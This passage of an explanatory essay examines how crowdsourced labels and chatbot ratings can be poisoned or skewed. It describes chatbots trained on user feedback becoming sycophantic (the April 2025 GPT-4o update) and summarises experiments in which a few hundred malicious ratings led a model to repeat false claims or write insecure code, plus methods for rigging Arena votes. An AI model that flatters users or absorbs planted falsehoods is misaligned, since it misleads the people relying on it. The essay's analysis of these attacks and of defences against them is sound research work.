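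The group submitted at most 200,000 false labels. In *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA* (2009), a forum thread started by a developer called Scott C, reCAPTCHA's support team said the group had typed that many challenges by hand. Many of those entries probably contained no false word, because the group had switched to typing only the control word. Neither von Ahn nor Maurer said how many words, if any, the campaign had corrupted.

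### How dilution protected reCAPTCHA

Von Ahn's reply made a better argument than the 2008 note because it relied on the volume of honest answers, which protects against false answers from people as well as programs. His claim can be roughly checked by assuming that all 200,000 entries were false and identical, that they arrived in a single week, and that reCAPTCHA spread them randomly over its unknown words. The check also assumes that reCAPTCHA processed 28 million such words a week, in line with the 4 million a day reported in 2008, and had no other safeguards.

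One answer in 2,000, or 0.05 per cent, was then false. The chance that a word's first three answers were all false is:

(1/2,000)³ = 1 in 8 billion

If each of 28 million words a week has a 1 in 8 billion chance of being corrupted, 0.0035 words are corrupted a week, or one in about five and a half years. With a hundred times as many false entries, 5 per cent of answers would be false. The chance per word would rise a millionfold, to 1 in 8,000, corrupting about 3,500 words a week. Von Ahn's estimate of "at least 100 times" was therefore about right.

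The number of words may have been higher by 2009. At the first year's rate of 2.7 challenges per word, 400 million challenges would have covered about 148 million words. A false spelling could also have been accepted after one or two honest answers, which makes acceptance up to ten times as likely. Even with both adjustments, the expected number of corrupted words in the week of the campaign is below 0.2.

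A larger attack was possible but would have corrupted few words for the effort. The fastest participants cast 30 votes a minute. At that speed, 20 million entries would take about 11,000 hours, or a week's full-time work for 280 people, and would corrupt one word for every 5,700 entries. The attack also would not have let voting programs back in, at least under the 2008 design, which served each different control word equally often. The agreed word would have come up only about once in 100,000 challenges, however many images carried it.

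### When dilution fails

Most websites receive far fewer answers than reCAPTCHA did. The table shows how the same 200,000 false entries would affect smaller systems with the same voting rule and ratio of words to answers.

| Answers per week | Share that are false | Words whose first three answers are all false |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 0.05% | 0.0035 of 28 million |
| 4 million | 5% | 35 of 280,000 |
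| 400,000 | 50% | 3,500 of 28,000 |

A system with a hundredth as many answers has 10,000 times as many corrupted words. Maurer acknowledged that small polls are easy to sway and said a blog post asking people to vote could probably swing a poll of 100 people.

The number of answers collected per item matters as much as the volume of false answers. If reCAPTCHA had accepted the first answer to every word and 0.05 per cent of those answers had been false, about 14,000 of the 28 million words would have been wrong. Collecting one answer per item often produces a better model when people make honest mistakes, but it also turns each deliberately false answer into a false label.

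Dilution also requires the operator to decide who sees which item. If the group could have chosen its words, 200,000 entries at three per word would have been enough to corrupt more than 66,000 words. A skip button gives attackers some of this choice, because they can skip items until a suitable one appears. A site that lets visitors choose what to rate gives them full choice, and chatbot users even write part of the conversation they are rating.

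Attackers need very few false answers to mislabel a rare type of item. Suppose a site collects three answers for each of 100,000 photographs, of which 200 show trams. Attackers who could get access to the tram photographs would need to supply two of the three answers for each one, or 400 in total. Only 0.13 per cent of all answers would be false, but every tram would have the wrong label. A model trained on these labels could learn to label trams as buses while its overall accuracy hardly changed.

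*Sync or Sink* (2025), a study of people who coordinate their data to influence an algorithm, found that a larger group could do worse than a group half its size if the larger group's members followed the plan much less consistently. The 2009 group had a simple plan that only required participants to remember one word.

### Many accounts, one person

An operator can limit each account to one answer per item, but one person may control many accounts. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of the field, warns that an attacker who gives the same answer from many accounts can make careful, independent workers look unreliable. The system may then reject the honest answers.

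*Smoke Screener or Straight Shooter* (2017) describes organised groups that posted fake reviews on Dianping, a Chinese review site. A leader ran some accounts personally, gave tasks to other people with highly ranked accounts, checked their reviews and paid them. The groups had a tutorial on making accounts behave like those of ordinary users. Such accounts have long and apparently honest records, so an operator who trusts people with good records may trust them too.

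Visitors who see a prompt on a login page often have no account, so the operator has only traces such as network addresses, cookies and response times. In the forum thread, reCAPTCHA's support team recommended recording these and looking for outliers. They also advised operators to appear to accept suspicious votes and remove them later, because immediate rejection would show attackers what had given them away. This advice was for polls, but it suits labels even better, since a training set usually doesn't need to be ready the same day.

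### Combining answers when some people lie

Methods that weight people by reliability can help a skilled attacker. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied methods for combining numerical ratings. One of them alternates between computing each item's weighted average and updating each person's weight:

weight = ln(everyone's total distance from the averages / this person's distance)

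Someone whose ratings account for a tenth of the total distance from the averages gets a weight of 2.3, and someone whose ratings account for a hundredth gets 4.6. If false ratings shift the averages towards them, the people who submitted them appear more reliable and gain weight, while honest people appear less reliable and lose weight.

Fang and colleagues calculated which ratings an attacker should submit to do the most damage. They tested the attack on a dataset in which 38 workers had rated the emotional tone of 700 documents from −100 to 100, with ten workers per document. When malicious workers made up 10 per cent of the total, or about four people, the average error reached 93.69. The experiments used squared distances, so the typical shift may have been about 10 points. In the worst case they studied, the attacker knew the combining method and every honest rating. Visitors to a login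 page can't see each other's answers, so an attacker there would know much less.

Fang and colleagues proposed two defences. The first divides the people who rated an item into groups, averages each group's ratings and takes the median of those averages. Suppose seven honest people give ratings between 18 and 22, and two liars answer 100. The plain average is about 38. If both liars fall into the same group of three, the group averages might be 20, 20 and 73, and the median is 20. But if they fall into different groups, the averages might be 46, 47 and 21, and the median of 46 is further from the honest ratings than the plain average is. This defence works only if most groups contain few or no liars. The second defence removes people whose ratings have an unusually large influence on the result. Both defences substantially reduced the errors in the experiments.

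*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes a method that first sorts people into honest and adversarial groups, then combines all the adversaries' answers to an item into one. The final calculation uses this combined answer alongside the honest ones, so a hundred colluders count as one annotator. The calculation can also reverse the adversaries' combined answers if they are usually wrong. But the sorting requires several answers from each person.

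### Guarantees without an honest majority

These defences cannot identify the truth from the answers alone if enough respondents lie. If only a quarter of respondents are honest, the others can form three groups of the same size, each as consistent as the honest group but with different answers. The data then doesn't show which of the four groups is honest. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that this problem affects almost every statistical task when a large share of the data is corrupt.

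*Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to learn from data that includes deliberately false answers. The algorithm can return a short list of possible results, at least one of which is close to the truth, or it can use a small amount of trusted data to choose between them.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) applied the second idea to crowdsourced ratings. An operator wants to find the best items in a large collection, such as the photographs most likely to show a bus. The paper assumes that at least a share α of raters are reliable, meaning that their ratings broadly follow the operator's own and their errors are independent. The rest may lie, collude and know exactly how the reliable raters behave. The operator assigns items to raters at random and personally rates a small random sample.

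The algorithm looks for large groups of raters who favour the same items. Reliable raters should form one such group. If they make up a fraction α of all raters, there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size, so at most four if a quarter of raters are reliable. The operator then uses their own ratings to decide which group to believe. In practice, two raters hardly ever see the same items, so the algorithm fills in the missing ratings by looking for a small number of patterns that explain the whole table. It also assumes that each rater favours the same number of items, which stops a spammer from gaining influence by giving top marks to half the collection.

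The operator chooses the items and makes these trusted ratings after everyone else has answered, so an attacker cannot prepare for the check. With control items, an attacker may recognise them and answer them honestly.

Steinhardt and colleagues proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability, the average quality of the chosen items is at most ε below that of the true best ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. If β is the share of items the operator wants to select, the work required grows in proportion to:

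ratings from each rater: 1 / (β · α³ · ε⁴)

ratings by the operator: ln(1 / (α · β · ε)) / (β · ε²)

Neither formula contains the number of raters, so in a collection with as many items as raters, the work per person stays constant as both numbers grow. The table sets β at one half and ε at 0.1. The theorem leaves out constant factors, so the figures show how the work grows but can't tell an operator how many ratings to order.

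| Unreliable accounts for every 1,000 reliable ones | Share reliable (α) | Ratings from each rater | Ratings by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 160,000 | 740 |
| 3,000 | 25% | 1,280,000 | 880 |
| 9,000 | 10% | 20,000,000 | 1,060 |

The operator's share of the work is manageable and barely increases as the number of fake accounts grows. The raters' share is far too large for a website whose visitors answer once or twice, although Steinhardt and colleagues say their figure for raters is probably higher than necessary.

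The guarantee also covers only the average quality of the selection. With ε at 0.1, up to a tenth of the photographs chosen as buses could show something else, and all of those could be trams. Checking a random sample is a poor way to find false answers about one kind of object. If trams make up 1 per cent of the items, a sample of 100 contains no trams 37 per cent of the time. An operator who suspects that attackers are targeting trams should check trams specifically.

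### Organised attempts to spoil training data

Opponents of generative AI have begun to interfere openly with training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 931,640 posts in 25 Reddit communities from November 2022 to June 2026. A keyword search followed by a language model found 3,312 posts that proposed, shared or discussed a concrete action against AI. Of these, 151 (4.6 per cent) concerned data poisoning. Far more concerned altering images to make them harder for models to learn from. The study mostly counted these posts separately from data poisoning, even when the tool was designed to poison a model.

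Much of the poisoning discussion concerned Poison Fountain, a service that sends faulty text and code to programs that collect web pages for AI training. Its Reddit community supplied 59 of the 151 posts, and its developer wrote more than half the posts in that community. Zhang and colleagues found errors in 68 per cent of a sample of Poison Fountain's output. Even so, 93.6 per cent of its code passed a public set of filters for training data, compared with 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Some of its output had reached Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. The researchers didn't train a model on this material, so its effect on models is unknown.

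The study doesn't list labelling prompts as a target. Its categories cover web crawling, training text and images, the documents a model looks up, and AI agents at work, but not CAPTCHAs or ratings. This is weak evidence that nobody attacks labelling prompts, because the search terms didn't include them either. When the researchers checked 2,000 random posts that their search had passed over, 31 described an action. That suggests about 14,000 such posts in the whole collection, over four times as many as the search found. The search missed nearly all the actions that fitted none of the named categories, and false answers to labelling prompts would probably have fitted none of them either.

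Other opponents do use prompts to protest. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), a study of how people talk about low-quality AI content, quotes users who urge each other to send feedback, lower their ratings and report posts in large numbers. Research on "algorithmic collective action", as *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) calls it, treats such coordination as a way for users to influence companies' models. If users sincerely dislike what they are rating, their answers are not false and do not count as poisoning. But the operator sees much the same pattern in both cases, with many attentive people giving matching answers.

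## Ratings of chatbot replies as training data

Nobody can prove that a low rating given in protest is false, or that the ratings chatbot users give every day are. Besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, some chatbots offer a heart, or show two replies to the same message and ask which the user prefers. Developers use these preference labels to train a reward model, which predicts how much people will like a reply, and then use its predictions to train the chatbot. The sixth assumption, that the answer expresses what the model should learn, is therefore most doubtful for these ratings.

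### How votes become a reward

A reward model trained on thumbs can be an ordinary classifier that estimates the probability of a thumbs-up. For choices between two replies, developers commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by comparing them in pairs. It gives each reply a score r, called its reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, the formula gives each reply a 50 per cent chance of winning. For each vote, the training penalty is −ln P, where P is the probability the formula gave the winning reply.

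Suppose a user asks about a business plan. One reply calls it brilliant, the other points out that the costs don't add up, and 60 per cent of people prefer the flattering one. The average penalty is smallest when P is 0.6, so the reward model learns this gap:

r_flattering − r_critical = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41

The estimated gap would usually fall between 0.01 and 0.81 with 100 voters, and between 0.37 and 0.45 with 10,000. More voters make the estimate more precise, but they do not move it towards zero, because the voters really do have the preference.

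The next stage of training can turn this mild preference into a strong habit. The developer trains the chatbot to earn higher rewards without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses β for the strength of the push towards high rewards. In the standard version, optimal training multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by e^(β × gap). If the chatbot originally gave the two replies equally often, the outcome is as follows:

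| β | Share of flattering replies after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

At the highest setting, the chatbot flatters nearly every user, although 40 per cent of voters preferred the criticism. Another common method is to generate several replies and keep the one with the highest reward. If half of the chatbot's replies are flattering and the reward model always scores those higher, the best of four is flattering 94 per cent of the time, however small the difference in scores.

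Real replies differ in many ways besides flattery. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises a more general result by Shapira and colleagues. Roughly, training makes a chatbot more sycophantic if the replies it already gives that endorse the user's view earn higher rewards on average than those that don't.

### Why taste has no control items

reCAPTCHA could check a visitor with a word whose spelling it knew, but no operator knows in advance which of two sensible replies a person will like. An operator can include a pair in which one reply is gibberish, to find out whether people are reading. It can also show the same pair again with the positions swapped, to catch people who always choose the reply on the left. Somebody who reads carefully and sincerely prefers flattery passes both checks.

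The methods for combining answers also lose their justification. Dawid–Skene assumes that each item has one true label, so it would treat the people who preferred the criticism as unreliable. Filters based on agreement can widen the reward gap. If the operator removes half of the 40 per cent who disagreed with the majority, the flattering reply's share of the votes rises from 60 to 75 per cent and the gap from 0.41 to 1.10.

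An accountant could check whether the costs in the business plan add up and label the reply accordingly. That question has a right answer, but it is different from the one the users answered. A developer who gives the accountant's label more weight than the users' ratings has decided that accuracy should sometimes override what users like.

### How often people prefer agreement

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured the preference for agreement in three datasets. Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, collects votes from visitors who compare two chatbots on their own questions. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries.

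The researchers, who work at Meta, used a language model to grade each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On 299 test items, the model's label for whether a reply agreed inappropriately matched the majority label of three researchers 92 per cent of the time. In the Arena votes, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 28.4 per cent of cases and less agreeable in 19.8 per cent, and the two were equally agreeable in the rest. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply won 59 per cent of the time, close to the figure in the business-plan example.

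However, agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
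| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the overall preference is therefore harmless, because people who are right like to be told so. The Arena figure for invalid claims is more worrying, because Arena voters judge replies to their own messages, and a reply that endorses a bad moral argument may be endorsing theirs. The Arena gap also grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, whereas in HH-RLHF it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9.

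The datasets also differ in their questions and pairs of replies, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of who was asked. Still, it is evidence against the idea that people everywhere reward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend drawing on more representative groups of annotators and rebalancing the data before training, so that votes for replies that agree with the user are not concentrated in cases where the user needs correcting.

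### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user ratings contributing to a fault in a widely used chatbot. OpenAI trains its chatbot with several weighted reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

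In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A simple calculation with invented figures illustrates how this can happen. Suppose the main signal favours an honest reply by 0.30, a signal based on thumbs favours a flattering one by 0.41, and the thumbs signal has weight w:

honest reply's advantage = 0.30 · (1 − w) − 0.41 · w

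The advantage is positive when the weight w is below 0.42 and negative when it is above 0.42. A developer could raise w several times without reversing the preference, and then reverse it with one more small increase.

The resulting model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had explicitly listed sycophancy as something to look for in hands-on testing. None of OpenAI's other pre-deployment tests measured sycophancy, and their results generally looked good.

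OpenAI had also run an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The test measured thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of replies and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal used in training. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that counts them. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable test results and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

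The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This account is good evidence that a developer can add user ratings, see encouraging results and still make its product worse, but weaker evidence of how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI wrote only that they had "likely" amplified the shift, and did not publish a comparison with the same update trained without them. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, so the changes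 to memory are a plausible second cause.

### What developers have said since

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published during the withdrawal, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Its fuller account added that the launch process would include sycophancy tests, that personality problems could block a release, and that some users might try new versions early in an opt-in phase. Three months later, OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) reported that the company had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. None of these statements gives the new weight of the thumbs data.

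OpenAI also looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them, so this measure can favour flattering replies, as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can.

Meta has published more detail about training on reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training on the hearts that people can add to a Meta AI chatbot reply by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies received one. Hearts were most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

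Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict hearts, counting every reply without one as a negative example. This is a large assumption, since most people who leave no heart have expressed no opinion. Even so, across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts. All three also had rewards for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and safety, weighted 0.3. Each version received at least a million messages from users.

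| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in the rate of hearts |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

If the baseline was close to 1 heart per 1,000 replies, the larger increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. Training on hearts made the chatbot more cheerful in general. Han and colleagues also describe versions that repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", because goodbyes attract hearts. Both versions trained on hearts scored lower for helpfulness and safety, although the one with the smaller weight lost little helpfulness.

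The reward model also gave low scores to some justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to counteract this. They consider hearts an incomplete measure of satisfaction and advise developers to combine them with checks on facts, helpfulness and safety.

They chose hearts partly because hearts were associated with continued use. Users whose rate of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent. This suggests that a developer who trains on return visits instead of ratings may be rewarding many of the same replies, though it does not show that hearts or thumbs-up cause people to stay.

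### Feedback inside the conversation

Users also give feedback in their next message, with remarks such as "Great job!" or "That's wrong". These unprompted remarks carry more detail than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied them in two public collections of conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M came from the Arena site, where people were often testing models. WildChat came from a free chatbot whose users agreed to share their conversations and mostly wanted help with everyday tasks.

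The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Feedback was common, making up more than half of the messages late in a conversation, but most of it was negative and praise was rare. They then used GPT-4o-mini to find feedback in much larger samples.

Praise was a doubtful guide to quality. In both collections, messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. On the Arena site, many of these messages were attempts to make a model break its safety rules, and users praised it when it complied. But in WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written of any group, so people may have been thanking the model for good work on hard tasks. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of replies in every group, so they were not a major cause of complaints.

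Liu and colleagues next trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on this feedback. One method made praised replies more likely and criticised ones less likely. In two others, the small models learned from new replies that the stronger GPT-4o-mini wrote to the requests that had led to complaints. GPT-4o-mini saw the complaint in one of these methods but not in the other. The table shows how models trained on WildChat data scored on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and WildBench, a harder set drawn from real requests. Another model graded the answers.

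| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New replies, complaint not shown | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Training on praise and complaints alone improved Mistral, which started from a low level, but hardly changed Vicuna. Showing GPT-4o-mini the user's complaint when it rewrote a reply improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones. On the hard questions, rewriting replies from randomly chosen conversations even worked better than concentrating on replies that had drawn complaints. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

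Misclassified feedback may partly explain the disappointing results. On whole conversations, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the researchers only 55 per cent of the time about whether a message contained praise, a complaint or neither. The experiments therefore tested what software could extract from the feedback in 2025, which may have been noisier than the feedback itself.

### Poisoning through ratings

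A dishonest user can write a message designed to draw out a particular reply and then rate that reply highly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether a user who can only write messages and rate replies could change a model for everyone. They used two open models with about 7 billion parameters each, Zephyr and Qwen 2.5, and report mainly on Zephyr. In most tests, they trained Zephyr on 2,000 ratings, 200 of them malicious and the rest from a public dataset.

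| Aim of the false ratings | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in an invented animal, two-option questions | 5% | 65% |
| Belief in false financial news, two-option questions | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code, two-option questions | – | 53% |
| Insecure code, written freely | – | 60% |

The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. When 100 malicious ratings were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73 per cent of the time. Dilution by honest answers protected reCAPTCHA because honest visitors typed the same words that attackers were shown. In this case, the honest chatbot ratings were about other subjects, so few of them contradicted the malicious ones.

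The effects were much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, it reverted to its earlier answers with training sets of up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40 per cent of the ratings were malicious. In a preliminary test with 5,000 malicious ratings out of 10,000, it repeated the falsehood in 16 per cent of its answers. Insecure code was the exception, perhaps because the model already produced it sometimes and the ratings only had to make it do so more often. Hillel and colleagues also reported smaller effects with a second training method, at 11 per cent on two-option questions and 5 per cent on open ones.

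The experiments did not involve any company's product. Commercial chatbots are much larger than the models tested, and their developers may filter ratings, limit their influence or combine them with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta do. An attacker would not know which ratings the developer used. Still, the experiments show that training on ratings can change what a model states as fact as well as its tone.

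Hillel and colleagues call for auditing and stronger safeguards but did not test any. In their study, the model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who runs only broad tests before a release could miss the damage. The developer would be more likely to find it by looking for unusual clusters of high ratings on one narrow subject and having someone check the facts or code in those replies. Limiting the number of ratings per account would also make an attack take more work.

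### Rigged votes on comparison sites

Arena shows visitors replies from two unnamed chatbots and reveals the names after they vote. Many people go there to compare models, so their votes are at best borderline incidental labels. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes determine a public ranking through the Bradley–Terry model, and the company shares conversations with developers who are working to improve their models. As early as March 2024, LMSYS (2024), the group then running the site, promised to publish 20 per cent of the votes from time to time and to give developers early access to comparisons that included their own models.

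Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, tested how easily someone could rig the ranking. Voters can't see the models' names, but the models' wording differs so much that simple software could identify a chosen model with more than 95 per cent accuracy. They then added false votes to a copy of the site's records, which held about 1.7 million real votes. Because any given model rarely appears, an attacker would need many more conversations than votes.

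| Change in rank | False votes | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack that could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. Bradley–Terry scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also help the attacker's chosen model, for instance by lowering the score of a rival ranked just above it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that three test models each moved more than four places when a tenth of the votes were malicious.

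The ranking can also change without dishonesty. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003 per cent of the votes could change the order at the top. In a collection of 1.7 million, that would be about 50 votes. Leading models often have nearly equal scores, so a tiny change in the votes can reverse their order without indicating much about their quality.

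For the same reason, these results are weak evidence about how well the votes would work as training data. The 3,127 false votes needed to reach first place would be less than 0.2 per cent of the 1.7 million. They would favour one model's style on every subject, and many honest votes would contradict them. They would probably have very little effect on a reward model trained on the whole collection. The experiments on false ratings suggest that the same number of votes could do more harm if they were concentrated on one narrow claim.

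Both groups told the site's operators about the weakness in 2024, and both ran their attacks on copies of the data. In a note in the paper by Huang and colleagues, Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the real ranking. It already had bot protection, voting rate limits and software to detect malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA.

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if the site had no defences. If the site ignored messages that anyone had already used, each action would cost the attacker about $2.20, and the 206,000 conversations needed to move a chatbot from fifth to first would cost about $453,000. Looking for odd voting patterns is less dependable, because attackers can vote in line with the public ranking whenever the chatbot they are promoting is absent. The site could catch them by publishing slightly altered scores,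 but honest readers would then get a less accurate ranking. Requiring logins also has a drawback, since people may vote differently when they are no longer anonymous.

### Developers who train for the votes

A developer can also climb the ranking without casting false votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 2 million comparisons and 243 models. It concluded that a few favoured companies had received much more data than others, and had privately tested many versions of a model before publishing only the best.

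Arena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site could handle. Arena estimated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes raises a score by about 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive. On Arena's scale, a model with an 11-point lead over its opponent wins 51.6 per cent of the time, and a model needs a lead of about 70 points to win 60 per cent of the time.

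The two sides also disagreed about how much a model gains from training on Arena data. The critics put the gain at 112 per cent. Arena objected that this figure came from a test of 500 questions graded by a language model, with no human votes. That is a fair objection to the figure, but it does not show that the gain would be small if measured by human votes.

Dominguez (2025) reports in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* that the organisers consider access to the data good because it helps developers serve the preferences of millions of people. Dominguez proposes releasing all of it, so that every developer has the same chance to train for the ranking. This would make the ranking fairer, but every developer would then train on the votes in which Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a marked preference for replies that endorse invalid moral claims.

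The experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta entered in the Arena in April 2025 differed substantially from the public one. The Arena's operators later said Meta should have made clear that it was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Their statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), also announced the release of more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and a separate test of the public version. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* now requires developers who want a score at launch to confirm in writing that the model tested is identical to the one they will release. Developers may still test several versions under code names, and Arena gives them the conversation data from those tests to help them improve their models.

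## Answers produced by machines

Developers who train chatbots on votes and sites that collect labels both assume that the answers come from people. This assumption has become less safe now that models can read pictures and operate web pages. The main problem is that a thousand answers from one model contain little more information than one answer, and the operator often doesn't know that they share a source. Accuracy is less of a concern, because the best models make fewer mistakes than people do on many simple prompts.

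### Whether the answer carries a human judgement

A machine can supply the answer to a labelling prompt in three ways.

| How the answer arises | What the person does | Human judgement of the item |
|---|---|---|
| A bot answers alone | Starts the bot, at most | None |
| A person passes on a chatbot's answer | Asks, and perhaps reads the reply | Little, unless the person also looks at the item |
| A person accepts a suggested answer | Sees the item and the suggestion | Some if the person checks, none if they only click |

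When a machine labels a photograph of a bus, the lack of human judgement does little harm as long as the answer is right and the operator knows where it came from. A preference label, however, is useless unless it reflects a person's judgement. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that an AI agent can answer a survey about shampoo fluently and at length although it has never used any. Similarly, when a bot clicks "Satisfied" under a video, the platform learns nothing about any viewer.

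Accepted suggestions are the hardest to classify, because the click is the same whether or not the visitor checked the answer. Visitors may correct obvious mistakes but accept subtle ones, as the people who checked labels in *Bias in the Loop* did. An operator can measure this by suggesting a few answers known to be wrong and counting how many visitors correct them.

### How well models answer simple prompts

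According to Live Science's *Are CAPTCHAs obsolete in the age of AI?*, software solved about 70 per cent of reCAPTCHA's picture challenges in 2016 and all of them by 2024. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of easy questions, 544 in all, more than half with pictures. One asks how many mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them.

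The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model on a small panel got it wrong in four tries, and kept a family only if at least three of four people solved its original question. The table shows how often a model was right on a single try, and how often it answered all four variants correctly four times each.

| Model | Single try | All 16 answers right |
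|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Individual people, working with pen and paper, answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly. The selection favoured people because it removed questions they found hard and kept ones that a model had answered wrongly. Even so, the five best models scored 96 to 98 per cent on a single try. The panel consisted of models available by the middle of 2026, so the questions were easier for newer models than the selection rule suggests.

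Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning helped little with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues cut the reasoning effort of one model, Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for getting all 16 answers right fell by only 3 points on visual tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following ones. People, unlike the models, did best on pictures and worst on logic and arithmetic. Many labelling prompts are pictures, which are what models handle worst.

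That weakness does not extend to every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2 per cent of questions about which objects in a scene are closer together or further to the left, while people correctly answered 87.2 per cent. The comparison is rough because people and models answered different subsets of the questions.

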